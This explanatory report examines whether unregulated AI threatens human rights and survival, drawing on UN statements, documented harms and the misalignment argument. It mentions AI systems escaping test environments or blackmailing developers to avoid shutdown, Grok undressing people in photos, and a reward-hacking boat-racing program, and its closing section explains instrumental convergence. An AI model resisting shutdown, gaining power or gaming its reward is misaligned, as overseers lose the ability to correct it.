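# Whether unregulated AI threatens human survival and human rights, and how the two concerns relate

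## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could pose "an existential risk to humanity". The Council is a body of 47 states that examines human rights around the world. Neither Türk nor the Council can make law for those states. His speech joined two concerns that have mostly had separate advocates. Human rights organisations have objected for years to what AI systems do to people now, in policing, hiring, welfare and surveillance. Other people, many of them AI researchers, have warned that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill or permanently subdue everyone. Many in both groups blame a lack of binding rules.

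### Türk's speech and letter

In *HRC 63*, a half-hour speech mostly about war, repression and poverty, Türk (2026) spoke briefly about AI. He said that the need to govern it was widely acknowledged and asked where the action was. In his view, delay benefits only the large technology companies, their owners and their enablers. He said that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology, and that the freedom they talk about was little more than "the freedom to exploit our data".

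Türk spoke only briefly about the existential risk itself, saying that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" and that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid a shutdown. He did not describe how such a system would cause a catastrophe or say how likely he thought one was. The speech adds a UN office's authority to the warning but no new evidence. Türk asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, which The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) explained as limits on what anyone may ever let the technology do. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security among companies. In the same passage, he asked his audience to consider what AI does to employment, democracy and the environment.

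A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. He wrote that the "current race towards ever more powerful AI" was a "step change towards greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat, and called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Two days earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay proposing that companies slow down enough for safeguards to catch up. Türk welcomed the essay but wanted governments to act as well. He asked the states that host the leading companies to make those companies report serious incidents, to verify what their systems can do, and to require checks on how the systems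 affect human rights. He also asked China and the United States to align their rules so that neither gains an advantage from laxer ones. He wrote that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported his complaint that the world relies almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices for everyone.

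Türk's emphasis had shifted over the year. In February, at a summit in New Delhi, he told UN News (2026) that inequity, bias and discrimination were the biggest human rights risk from the rapid spread of AI. He also said that AI's impact is ultimately about power and who exercises it and how. He was still talking about power in November, when Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026) reported his view that AI sounds futuristic but rests on an ancient story of power, and that people run it in an almost medieval way.

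The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded, joined the two concerns before Türk did. They wrote that AI poses "an existential threat to humanity" without proper global regulation, and in the same statement asked for safeguards to keep its use consistent with human rights treaties. In a March 2026 declaration, published with AI researchers and Nobel laureates, The Elders (2026) wrote that AI's harms "are already visible, and expanding rapidly".

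### Three claims that can come apart

Statements like these contain at least three claims. The rights claim is that AI systems already violate human rights. The survival claim is that AI could end humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. The common-cause claim is that the same conditions produce both dangers, so the same measures would reduce both. People who accept all three tend to present them as a single claim, which makes it easy to miss that any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

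Either claim could be true without the other. If progress in AI stopped tomorrow, police forces would keep the face-recognition software they have already bought and landlords would keep their tenant-screening tools, so the rights claim could be true even if the survival claim were false. The survival threat could also arise in a country with exemplary laws, where every AI product passes a test for discrimination and nobody's data is shared without consent. A laboratory there could still train a system that pursues goals its developers never intended, a failure researchers call misalignment, and find that nobody can shut it down, even if AI had violated nobody's rights until then.

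Both dangers could also be real but unrelated. Hiring software may discriminate because it learned from a company's skewed records of past hiring, while loss of control may come from an unsolved technical problem in giving machines goals. Correcting the records would not solve the technical problem. The common-cause claim could be true even if neither danger existed. Governments might have adopted one set of rules early, with inspections and liability strict enough to stop companies from rushing products out. If that haste would have endangered both people's rights and their survival, the common-cause claim would be true and the other two false.

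Evidence for one claim can still bear on another. If a company ignores complaints about discrimination, that is some reason to doubt that it will heed warnings about control. But the claims rest on different kinds of evidence. A court or an auditor can establish that a system violated somebody's rights. Nobody could study human extinction after it happened, so the survival claim has to rest on experiments with existing systems, theory and expert judgement.

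People also organise around these concerns separately. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four recent open letters on AI governance. In one, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, addressed the US government. In another, 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from the "global majority" (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America), asked for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance. The letters expressed concern about the speed of development and a wish for independent oversight, yet relatively few people signed more than one. This small overlap suggests that the alliance Türk speaks for is still limited, though it does not prove disagreement, because who signs a letter depends on professional networks as well as beliefs.

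### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its academic meaning in 2002: a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord simplified the definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. This covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with no way out.

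Under both definitions, a catastrophe can be existential without causing extinction, but the damage must be permanent. Ord would count a world government as an existential catastrophe if it used AI to watch every citizen and crush every opponent so effectively that no one could ever overthrow it, even though billions of people might live under it. He could say the same of a world in which machines made every important decision and people had lost the means to take any of them back. A war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

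The concept's breadth brings it closer to human rights, since a permanent tyranny would consist of rights violations. It also introduces a value judgement. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be a loss, but whether a peaceful world that never developed further would have lost its "potential" depends on what one thinks humanity ought to become. People who fear AI for ordinary reasons may have no view on that.

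Türk has used the word "existential" both strictly and loosely. The phrase "existential risk to humanity" in his speech fits Bostrom's and Ord's sense, but "existential risks to every aspect of our lives" in his letter does not, because severe damage to an aspect of life such as privacy or work could be reversible. The sentence in the letter can be read as predicting either extinction or serious harm to every part of life.

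The word "risk" can also refer to very different probabilities. The statement that AI *could* end humanity is true even if the chance is one in a billion. An Anthropic employee quoted in The New Indian Express made a much stronger claim, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Disputes about the survival claim are nearly always about how high the probability is.

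### Human rights, and who owes what

A human right is a claim that a person holds against someone with a duty to honour it. In international law, that duty falls first on the state. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 listed the rights, and two treaties of 1966 made most of them binding on the countries that ratify them. The first treaty covers civil and political rights, such as life and privacy, and the second covers economic, social and cultural rights, such as food and health. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second. Türk's list of threatened rights draws on both, so each of the two leading AI countries has accepted only part of it under the main treaties.

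Lawyers divide a state's human rights duties into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. To respect the right to privacy, for example, a government must not itself scan the faces of a peaceful crowd. To protect the right, it must also stop private companies from doing so unlawfully. To fulfil the right, it must set up what people need to enjoy it, such as a regulator that can hear their complaints. Duties that require a state to act, rather than only hold back, are called positive obligations. Most arguments for regulating AI companies are based on the duty to protect.

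In a June 2026 report, Türk's office applied these duties to every stage of an AI system's life. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the duties hold when anyone designs, develops, procures, sells, deploys or operates a system. This is broader than much existing law, which covers only how someone uses a finished product.

Human rights treaties bind states, so a company cannot breach one. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address that gap. They restate the state's duty to protect human rights, give companies a responsibility to respect them, and call for remedies when either is not met. Under the Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products or business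 partners. It does this mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying actual and potential effects on people, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked, and reporting on it.

The Principles describe conduct that society expects, but they are not law. A company that ignores them faces legal consequences only where a country has written them into legislation. Türk asks states to make due diligence mandatory, which would turn an expectation into a legal duty. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) describes due diligence as the foundational concept of his office's June report too.

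The Principles bear on the survival claim because they cover *potential* harm. Under them, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, was thinking of mines, factories and security guards, but that instruction is not limited to harms that have already happened.

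A rights harm is an injury to an internationally recognised human right that an AI system causes, enables or worsens. It has a victim and raises the legal question of who is responsible. An existential risk can exist before anyone has been harmed and without anyone being at fault. For example, a burst of radiation from a nearby star could end humanity without violating anybody's rights. Rights can also be violated without putting humanity at risk, as when an algorithm wrongly stops one family's benefits.

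### What "unregulated" can mean

Taken literally, "unregulated" means that no law applies, which is rarely true. A company that sells an AI system is still subject to contract law and criminal law, among other laws. In its 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights described a "rapid, mainly unregulated, uptake of AI systems" by states and businesses. Yet ReliefWeb reported that the same experts found states moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, although the new laws were fragmented and had broad exceptions, so by "mainly unregulated" they must mean something like "patchily regulated".

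More often, critics mean that the only law that applies is general law not written with AI in mind. They disagree about how much is missing. AUDRi's *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) asked governments to implement their existing rules on data protection, competition and particular industries. It also demanded a ban or suspension of any AI technology that cannot comply with human rights law. A committee of the British Parliament has since judged existing law inadequate to protect human rights from AI and called for a new bill, according to TRT Haber's *İnsan hakları için yapay zeka yasa tasarısı çağrısı*.

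General law can still restrict AI. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A government that can hold back the most advanced models in its territory has not left them unregulated in any ordinary sense, even if it has no law defining a safe model.

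A third meaning is that companies have made promises that no one can compel them to keep. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump said that he and the leaders of a large group of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord, described in Daily Sabah's *Top tech CEOs agree to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Türk had written that arrangements of this type were "nowhere near sufficient". Such a promise may change what a company does, especially if customers and employees are watching, but it gives an injured person no legal claim.

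Finally, binding rules may exist without anyone to enforce them. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for breaches until a year later.

These distinctions matter because "unregulated AI threatens us" is partly a claim about causes. It implies that suitable rules would remove or reduce the threat. If the problem is weak enforcement, a new statute may change little. If a state has passed a law that authorises intrusive surveillance, the harm occurs under regulation and the law is part of the problem. If nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable system under control, a rule that requires control cannot supply that knowledge, though it could forbid anyone to build the system in the meantime.

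### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on AI often call rights harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". In their 2020 paper *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised these labels for combining four separate questions: whether the concern is about present or future AI capabilities, whether the effects are immediate or lasting, whether they are well understood or speculative, and whether they are extreme in scale. People who hear "near-term" tend to assume that a harm comes from present AI and that its effects are immediate, well understood and less extreme.

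The answers often differ. A government can build a national database of faces with technology that has existed for years, and later governments can use it for decades. A model already on sale might help someone prepare a biological attack, with uncertain and possibly enormous consequences. Neither case fits either label well, so people who use only those two labels will tend to overlook both.

The labels also fit less well now because some of the people building AI no longer expect the existential danger to be far off. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that those people believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Global Issues reported. In the July letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of the leading companies said that their firms believe they could be "close to automating AI research",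 with effects on the pace of progress that are hard to predict. Others forecast much slower progress. Fortune (2025) found that predictions of when a system will outperform people at nearly everything ranged from the late 2020s to doubts that current technology can ever produce one.

The insiders know the technology well, but they may be wrong about the dates, because working on it all day may lead them to overestimate it. Still, anyone who calls their warning "long-term" has decided that they are wrong about the dates before looking at their arguments. The term "near-term" is similarly unfair to people whose rights AI has violated, because it suggests that the problem will pass.

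## What harm to human rights has AI already done?

Inquiries, courts and regulators in several countries have found that automated systems violated people's rights. Their findings are the best evidence that AI threatens human rights, because investigators could often read internal documents and question the officials involved. The evidence is most complete for welfare, where the cases are oldest, and least complete for war, where governments keep most of the documents secret.

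### Equality and social security

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using software to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. High-scoring applications went to a civil servant for extra checks. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, DutchNews (2021) reported, citing the research for Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm, adds that the authority treated dual nationality and a low income as signs of risk.

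The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, according to Amnesty International. It often demanded back the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork error. In December 2020 the Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each family it had wronged, and it resigned over the scandal the following month. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then analysed every application from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority had singled out parents of foreign descent up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

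The software was only part of this. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts. Officials and judges had interpreted the law so harshly that a small error could ruin a family financially. The model helped to select which families faced this treatment, and it made the selection discriminatory. Such discrimination was already illegal, but the Dutch data protection regulator did not fine the tax authority for it until December 2021, long after the damage. The fine was €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes another Dutch agency that was by then using a discriminatory system to detect fraud among students.

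Even an unbiased screening program can flag mostly innocent people, because honest claimants far outnumber cheats. Suppose that 1,000,000 people claim a benefit and that 1 percent of them, or 10,000, cheat. A program catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 9,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people, so about 85 percent of the 58,500 people flagged are innocent. An official who knows only that the program catches nine cheats in ten might easily assume that most of the people flagged are cheats. Cutting the error rate among honest claimants from 5 percent to 1 percent would still leave 9,900 innocent people flagged, slightly more than half of the total.

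If the program is biased, those innocent people will come disproportionately from some groups. Suppose that a fifth of the claimants belong to a minority that cheats no more than anyone else, and that the program flags its honest members at twice the rate of other honest people. If the program still wrongly flags 49,500 people in total, 16,500 of them, or a third, will belong to the minority.

The harm depends on what the state does with the list. If an official checks each file and asks for a payslip, 49,500 people are inconvenienced, but if the computer sends each of them a bill, the state has falsely accused them all.

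Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme billed benefit recipients for debts it calculated by comparing the incomes they had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records held yearly totals, so the program spread each total evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the program would assign an income of A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights and calculate a debt for undeclared earnings while on benefits. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

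Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Mothers told a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

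Robodebt was hardly AI. The program did not learn from data or make predictions, and its calculations could have been done in a spreadsheet. Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, called income averaging "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted. Automation increased the volume. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, and under Robodebt the government sent about that many letters a week. The case is good evidence that a state can harm people on a huge scale once it stops checking a computer's output, but we can learn little from it about machine learning.

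Australia also had laws that applied to its scheme. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government carried on until the Federal Court ruled against it in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement that newspapers valued at A$1.2 billion, but only A$112 million of that was compensation. The rest was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

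### Liberty and privacy

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, for a theft of watches he did not commit. Software had compared a blurry frame from a shop's camera with a database of photographs and returned his old driving-licence picture as a possible match. A detective put the picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours.

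The line-up added almost no independent evidence, because a face search returns the people who most resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick whomever the software has picked. The screening arithmetic applies here too. If a search wrongly matches one face in 100,000 and the database holds 10 million, it will return 100 innocent people, and the thief may not be in the database at all. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 face-recognition algorithms and found that many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones.

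Detroit paid Williams US$300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match or a line-up that follows directly from one. Other police forces had not agreed to this. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation), who was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Prosecutors dropped the case in July. The Post's count is small compared with the Dutch and Australian figures, but it includes only people who found out that facial recognition had led police to them.

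AI also does harm when it works as intended, such as when states use face recognition on protesters. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures on social media and found him in the metro a few days later, apparently with live face-recognition cameras. A court fined him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to freedom of expression and private life. The judges had to infer that the police had used face recognition, since Russian law did not require officers to record it. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction by the time of the ruling, so Glukhin had little prospect of collecting the award.

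China has gone much further in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. A policing platform there combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people for investigation. According to a leaked police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The camps were a political decision, but police probably could not have screened a whole population so quickly by hand.

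Türk told the Human Rights Council in September that digital surveillance is becoming a more powerful tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, among other countries. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants states to treat real-time remote face recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing as fundamentally incompatible with human rights, ReliefWeb reported. Making systems more accurate would not remedy the harm from these uses, and might make it worse.

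### Life

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157 (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. In May, the head of US Central Command said the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

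A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. Their finding is not binding, and the US State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

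*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that merges intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Maven, which Palantir supplies, contained Anthropic's model Claude, and The Decoder reported that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

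Whether AI had a part in the choice of the school is much less clear. No published official finding shows that a program put it on the list. The leaks point to several failures by people and institutions:

- Years earlier an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but the targeting staff missed it because their systems did not connect to the one that held it, The Decoder reported.
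- Officials ignored repeated alerts in the targeting software that told them to re-check old intelligence, three sources told CNN, and they did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- The Pentagon had cut the teams that help to draw up lists of schools and other protected sites by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026).

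International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's unreleased review attributes the strike to outdated intelligence, the staffing cuts, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline overstates this by naming only the AI system. If CNN's sources are right, the software issued the warning and people overrode it.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the decision process was at fault whether or not it included AI. US forces killed civilians by mistake long before Maven, and a study of more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. But Crootof accepts that AI can multiply such errors, because it lets each operator engage more targets and people tend to defer to a machine's conclusions (automation bias). Larry Lewis,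 a former US government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor, saying that AI which merely copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

Present evidence suggests that AI's most likely contribution at Minab was to give commanders targets faster than the remaining staff could check them. This is inferred from the pace of the strikes and the size of the staff cuts, and only the full inquiry could confirm it. An investigating officer submitted a first version in April, but Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent.

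Existing law already applied to this strike. Armed forces must take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, and the United States does not dispute that this rule binds it. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concluded that the attack almost certainly broke the rule. But the families of the dead lack a remedy. Crootof points out that neither international nor US law offers civilians compensation for an accident of war, and the United States calls most such strikes accidents.

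Israel's war in Gaza produced a comparable dispute two years earlier. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, about 10 percent of them wrongly. They said officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. If those figures are right, up to 3,700 people were on the list in error. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the program is a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

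In all these cases a person at least approved the strike. But on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, apparently without anyone having approved the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised the evidence that Ukrainian officials and experts gave The New York Times. The drones in the group had cameras but no antennas, and none transmitted a radio signal. Each contained a small Nvidia computer, and its code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise. An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the station and then select its own target, such as a propane tank. The Insider added that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of the tanks.

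The physical evidence for autonomy is good, though it comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the newspaper's article. It is less clear that autonomy caused the deaths, because a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and a remote pilot with the same orders might have killed as many people or more.

Ukrainian drones may have killed people without human involvement even earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) described a claim that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to SOFX, no footage shows the drones hitting anyone, and investigators inferred the deaths afterwards from what they found on the ground. Türk has joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.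 The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

### Dignity and the protection of children

Sexual deepfakes are fake images, usually of women or girls, that a program makes from ordinary photographs. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, schoolchildren used an app to create nude pictures of classmates, some as young as 11, and shared them on WhatsApp. The following year, a youth court convicted 15 of the children under Spain's existing law against making child abuse images and put each on probation for a year.

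Mainstream companies then brought the technology to a mass audience. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted swimwear as sexualised, so the total includes many pictures that no court would consider abusive, but even a small fraction of it would mean many victims. In 2025 the British Parliament had made it a crime to create such images, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but gave them a year to comply.

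AI makes faking a photograph quick and easy. It used to take skill and time, and few people would have gone to that trouble to fake one of a classmate.

Cause is much harder to establish in the lawsuits over chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product whose maker could be liable for defects. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had urged him more than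 100 times to seek help.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote, and others may be alive because of it, so a death after such a conversation proves little by itself. The transcripts are better evidence, because a court can read what the program told a particular child and judge whether a careful company would have allowed it. After these deaths, California passed a law in October 2025 that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts.

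### Attributing and counting the harm

Measuring the harm AI has done requires comparing what happened with what people would have done without it. Often this is impossible because outsiders don't know whether AI was used. An American airstrike on 2 February 2024 killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Later that month, a Central Command official told Bloomberg that AI had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes that day. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that when reporters asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, the command replied that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. Both statements may be true, but his family cannot check whether AI was involved in his death.

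People also disagree about what counts as AI and whether to blame the machine, even when they agree on the facts. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor treats this as a disaster of human error from a time when there was almost no AI. Crootof calls it a textbook case of automation bias, because the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed the label over contrary data.

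Incident databases have all these problems too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. Its entry on the Zaporizhzhia strike, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), has an AI-written summary that calls the strike "one of the first confirmed cases" of its kind, but "confirmed" overstates the evidence. Stanford University's AI Index found 233 new incidents for 2024 in the separate AI Incident Database, 56 percent more than in 2023. That increase could come from more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it.

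A count of incidents is also a poor measure of injury, because one entry may stand for a single wrongful arrest and another for 400,000 false debts. The databases may miss harms that a state hides or that happen where few reporters work. They are useful for showing what kinds of harm occur, but not how common those harms are or how often AI worked without hurting anyone.

### Benefits to the same rights

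The best evidence that AI has benefited human rights concerns the right to health. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors who used AI to read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers than doctors who did not, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. In the follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 12 percent fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings. Because that difference was small, the researchers concluded only that the AI-supported method was no worse, but a randomised trial of this size is still better evidence than exists for most of the harms above. Live captions and spoken descriptions of images have also made conversations and documents accessible to many deaf and blind people.

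AI can also help expose abuses. In 2023 The New York Times used it to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters from 2,000-pound bombs, and reporters then confirmed more than 200 by eye. After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence before strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Türk told Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief*, that AI could be "a fantastic tool" for health care, education and the climate.

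These benefits do not cancel the injuries, because they went to different people. A Swedish woman's early diagnosis does not help an Australian with a false debt, and human rights law does not let a state violate one person's rights because it has served another's. The benefits do affect the choice of remedy. A ban on all software that scores people by risk would also end the breast-screening program, while a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect patients' care.

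### Missing law and ignored law

In the cases with the most victims, the law already forbade what happened. Dutch officials broke rules on discrimination and data protection, Australian officials had no legal basis for the debts they claimed from people, and the legal duty to verify targets is decades old. In each case the state was the offender, and its victims usually could not see how it had singled them out. These cases count against the simple version of the rights claim, that AI harms people because nobody has regulated it.

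Elsewhere, the law had gaps. No US federal statute governs how police use face recognition, there were no rules specific to companion chatbots until after children had died, and there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Russian and Chinese authorities used surveillance that their laws allowed.

Rules that let outsiders see automated decisions would help both where the law is ignored and where it is missing, because people can challenge only what they know about. The Robodebt commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, The Standard reported. In May 2026, five years after the childcare scandal brought down the Dutch government, NL Times reported that a commission was still warning about discrimination in data-driven fraud profiling and wanted the practice to stop.

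## How strong is the case that AI could end or disempower humanity?

No AI system has come close to ending humanity or seizing control of it, so people who argue that AI threatens human survival have to infer how far more capable systems would behave from how current ones do. They mostly describe two routes to disaster. Either an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop it, or people deliberately use AI to make a weapon that kills almost everyone. Some researchers add slower routes, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses.

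### The argument from misalignment

The argument about unintended goals has four premises:

- AI systems will exceed human ability in the skills that bring power, such as science, hacking, planning and persuasion.
- Their goals may differ from the ones their developers intended.
- Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system with the wrong goal will tend to gain power and avoid a shutdown.
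- People may fail to notice or correct this in time.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of setting goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers of modern AI have a further problem because they do not write a goal into the system. They train it by rewarding whatever scores well on some measure, such as passing a test or pleasing a rater. The measure is a proxy objective, a stand-in for what they want, and a system can satisfy it while missing the real aim. About a decade ago, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

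Philosophers call the premise about power "instrumental convergence". A system whose goal is to raise a company's profits has a reason to resist being shut down, even without a fear of death, if it can work out that it will raise no profits once it is off. It has similar reasons to acquire money and computing power, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. But this applies only to a system that plans towards some outcome in the world. A program that has learned to answer a question and then stop gains nothing by staying on. Much of the disagreement among experts is about how closely future systems will resemble single-minded planners.

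In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely each step in a version of the argument was by 2070, assuming the earlier steps held. He gave 65 percent to the technology being feasible, 80 percent to strong incentives to build it, and 40 percent to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He gave 65 percent to some of the unsafe systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40 percent to those systems permanently disempowering nearly everyone, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

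The result depends heavily on the middle steps. Doubling the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems, with everything else unchanged, gives 10 percent. Assigning only 10 percent to that step and to each of the next two gives about one in 2,000. Neither set of estimates is obviously mistaken, so the evidence for each premise matters a good deal.

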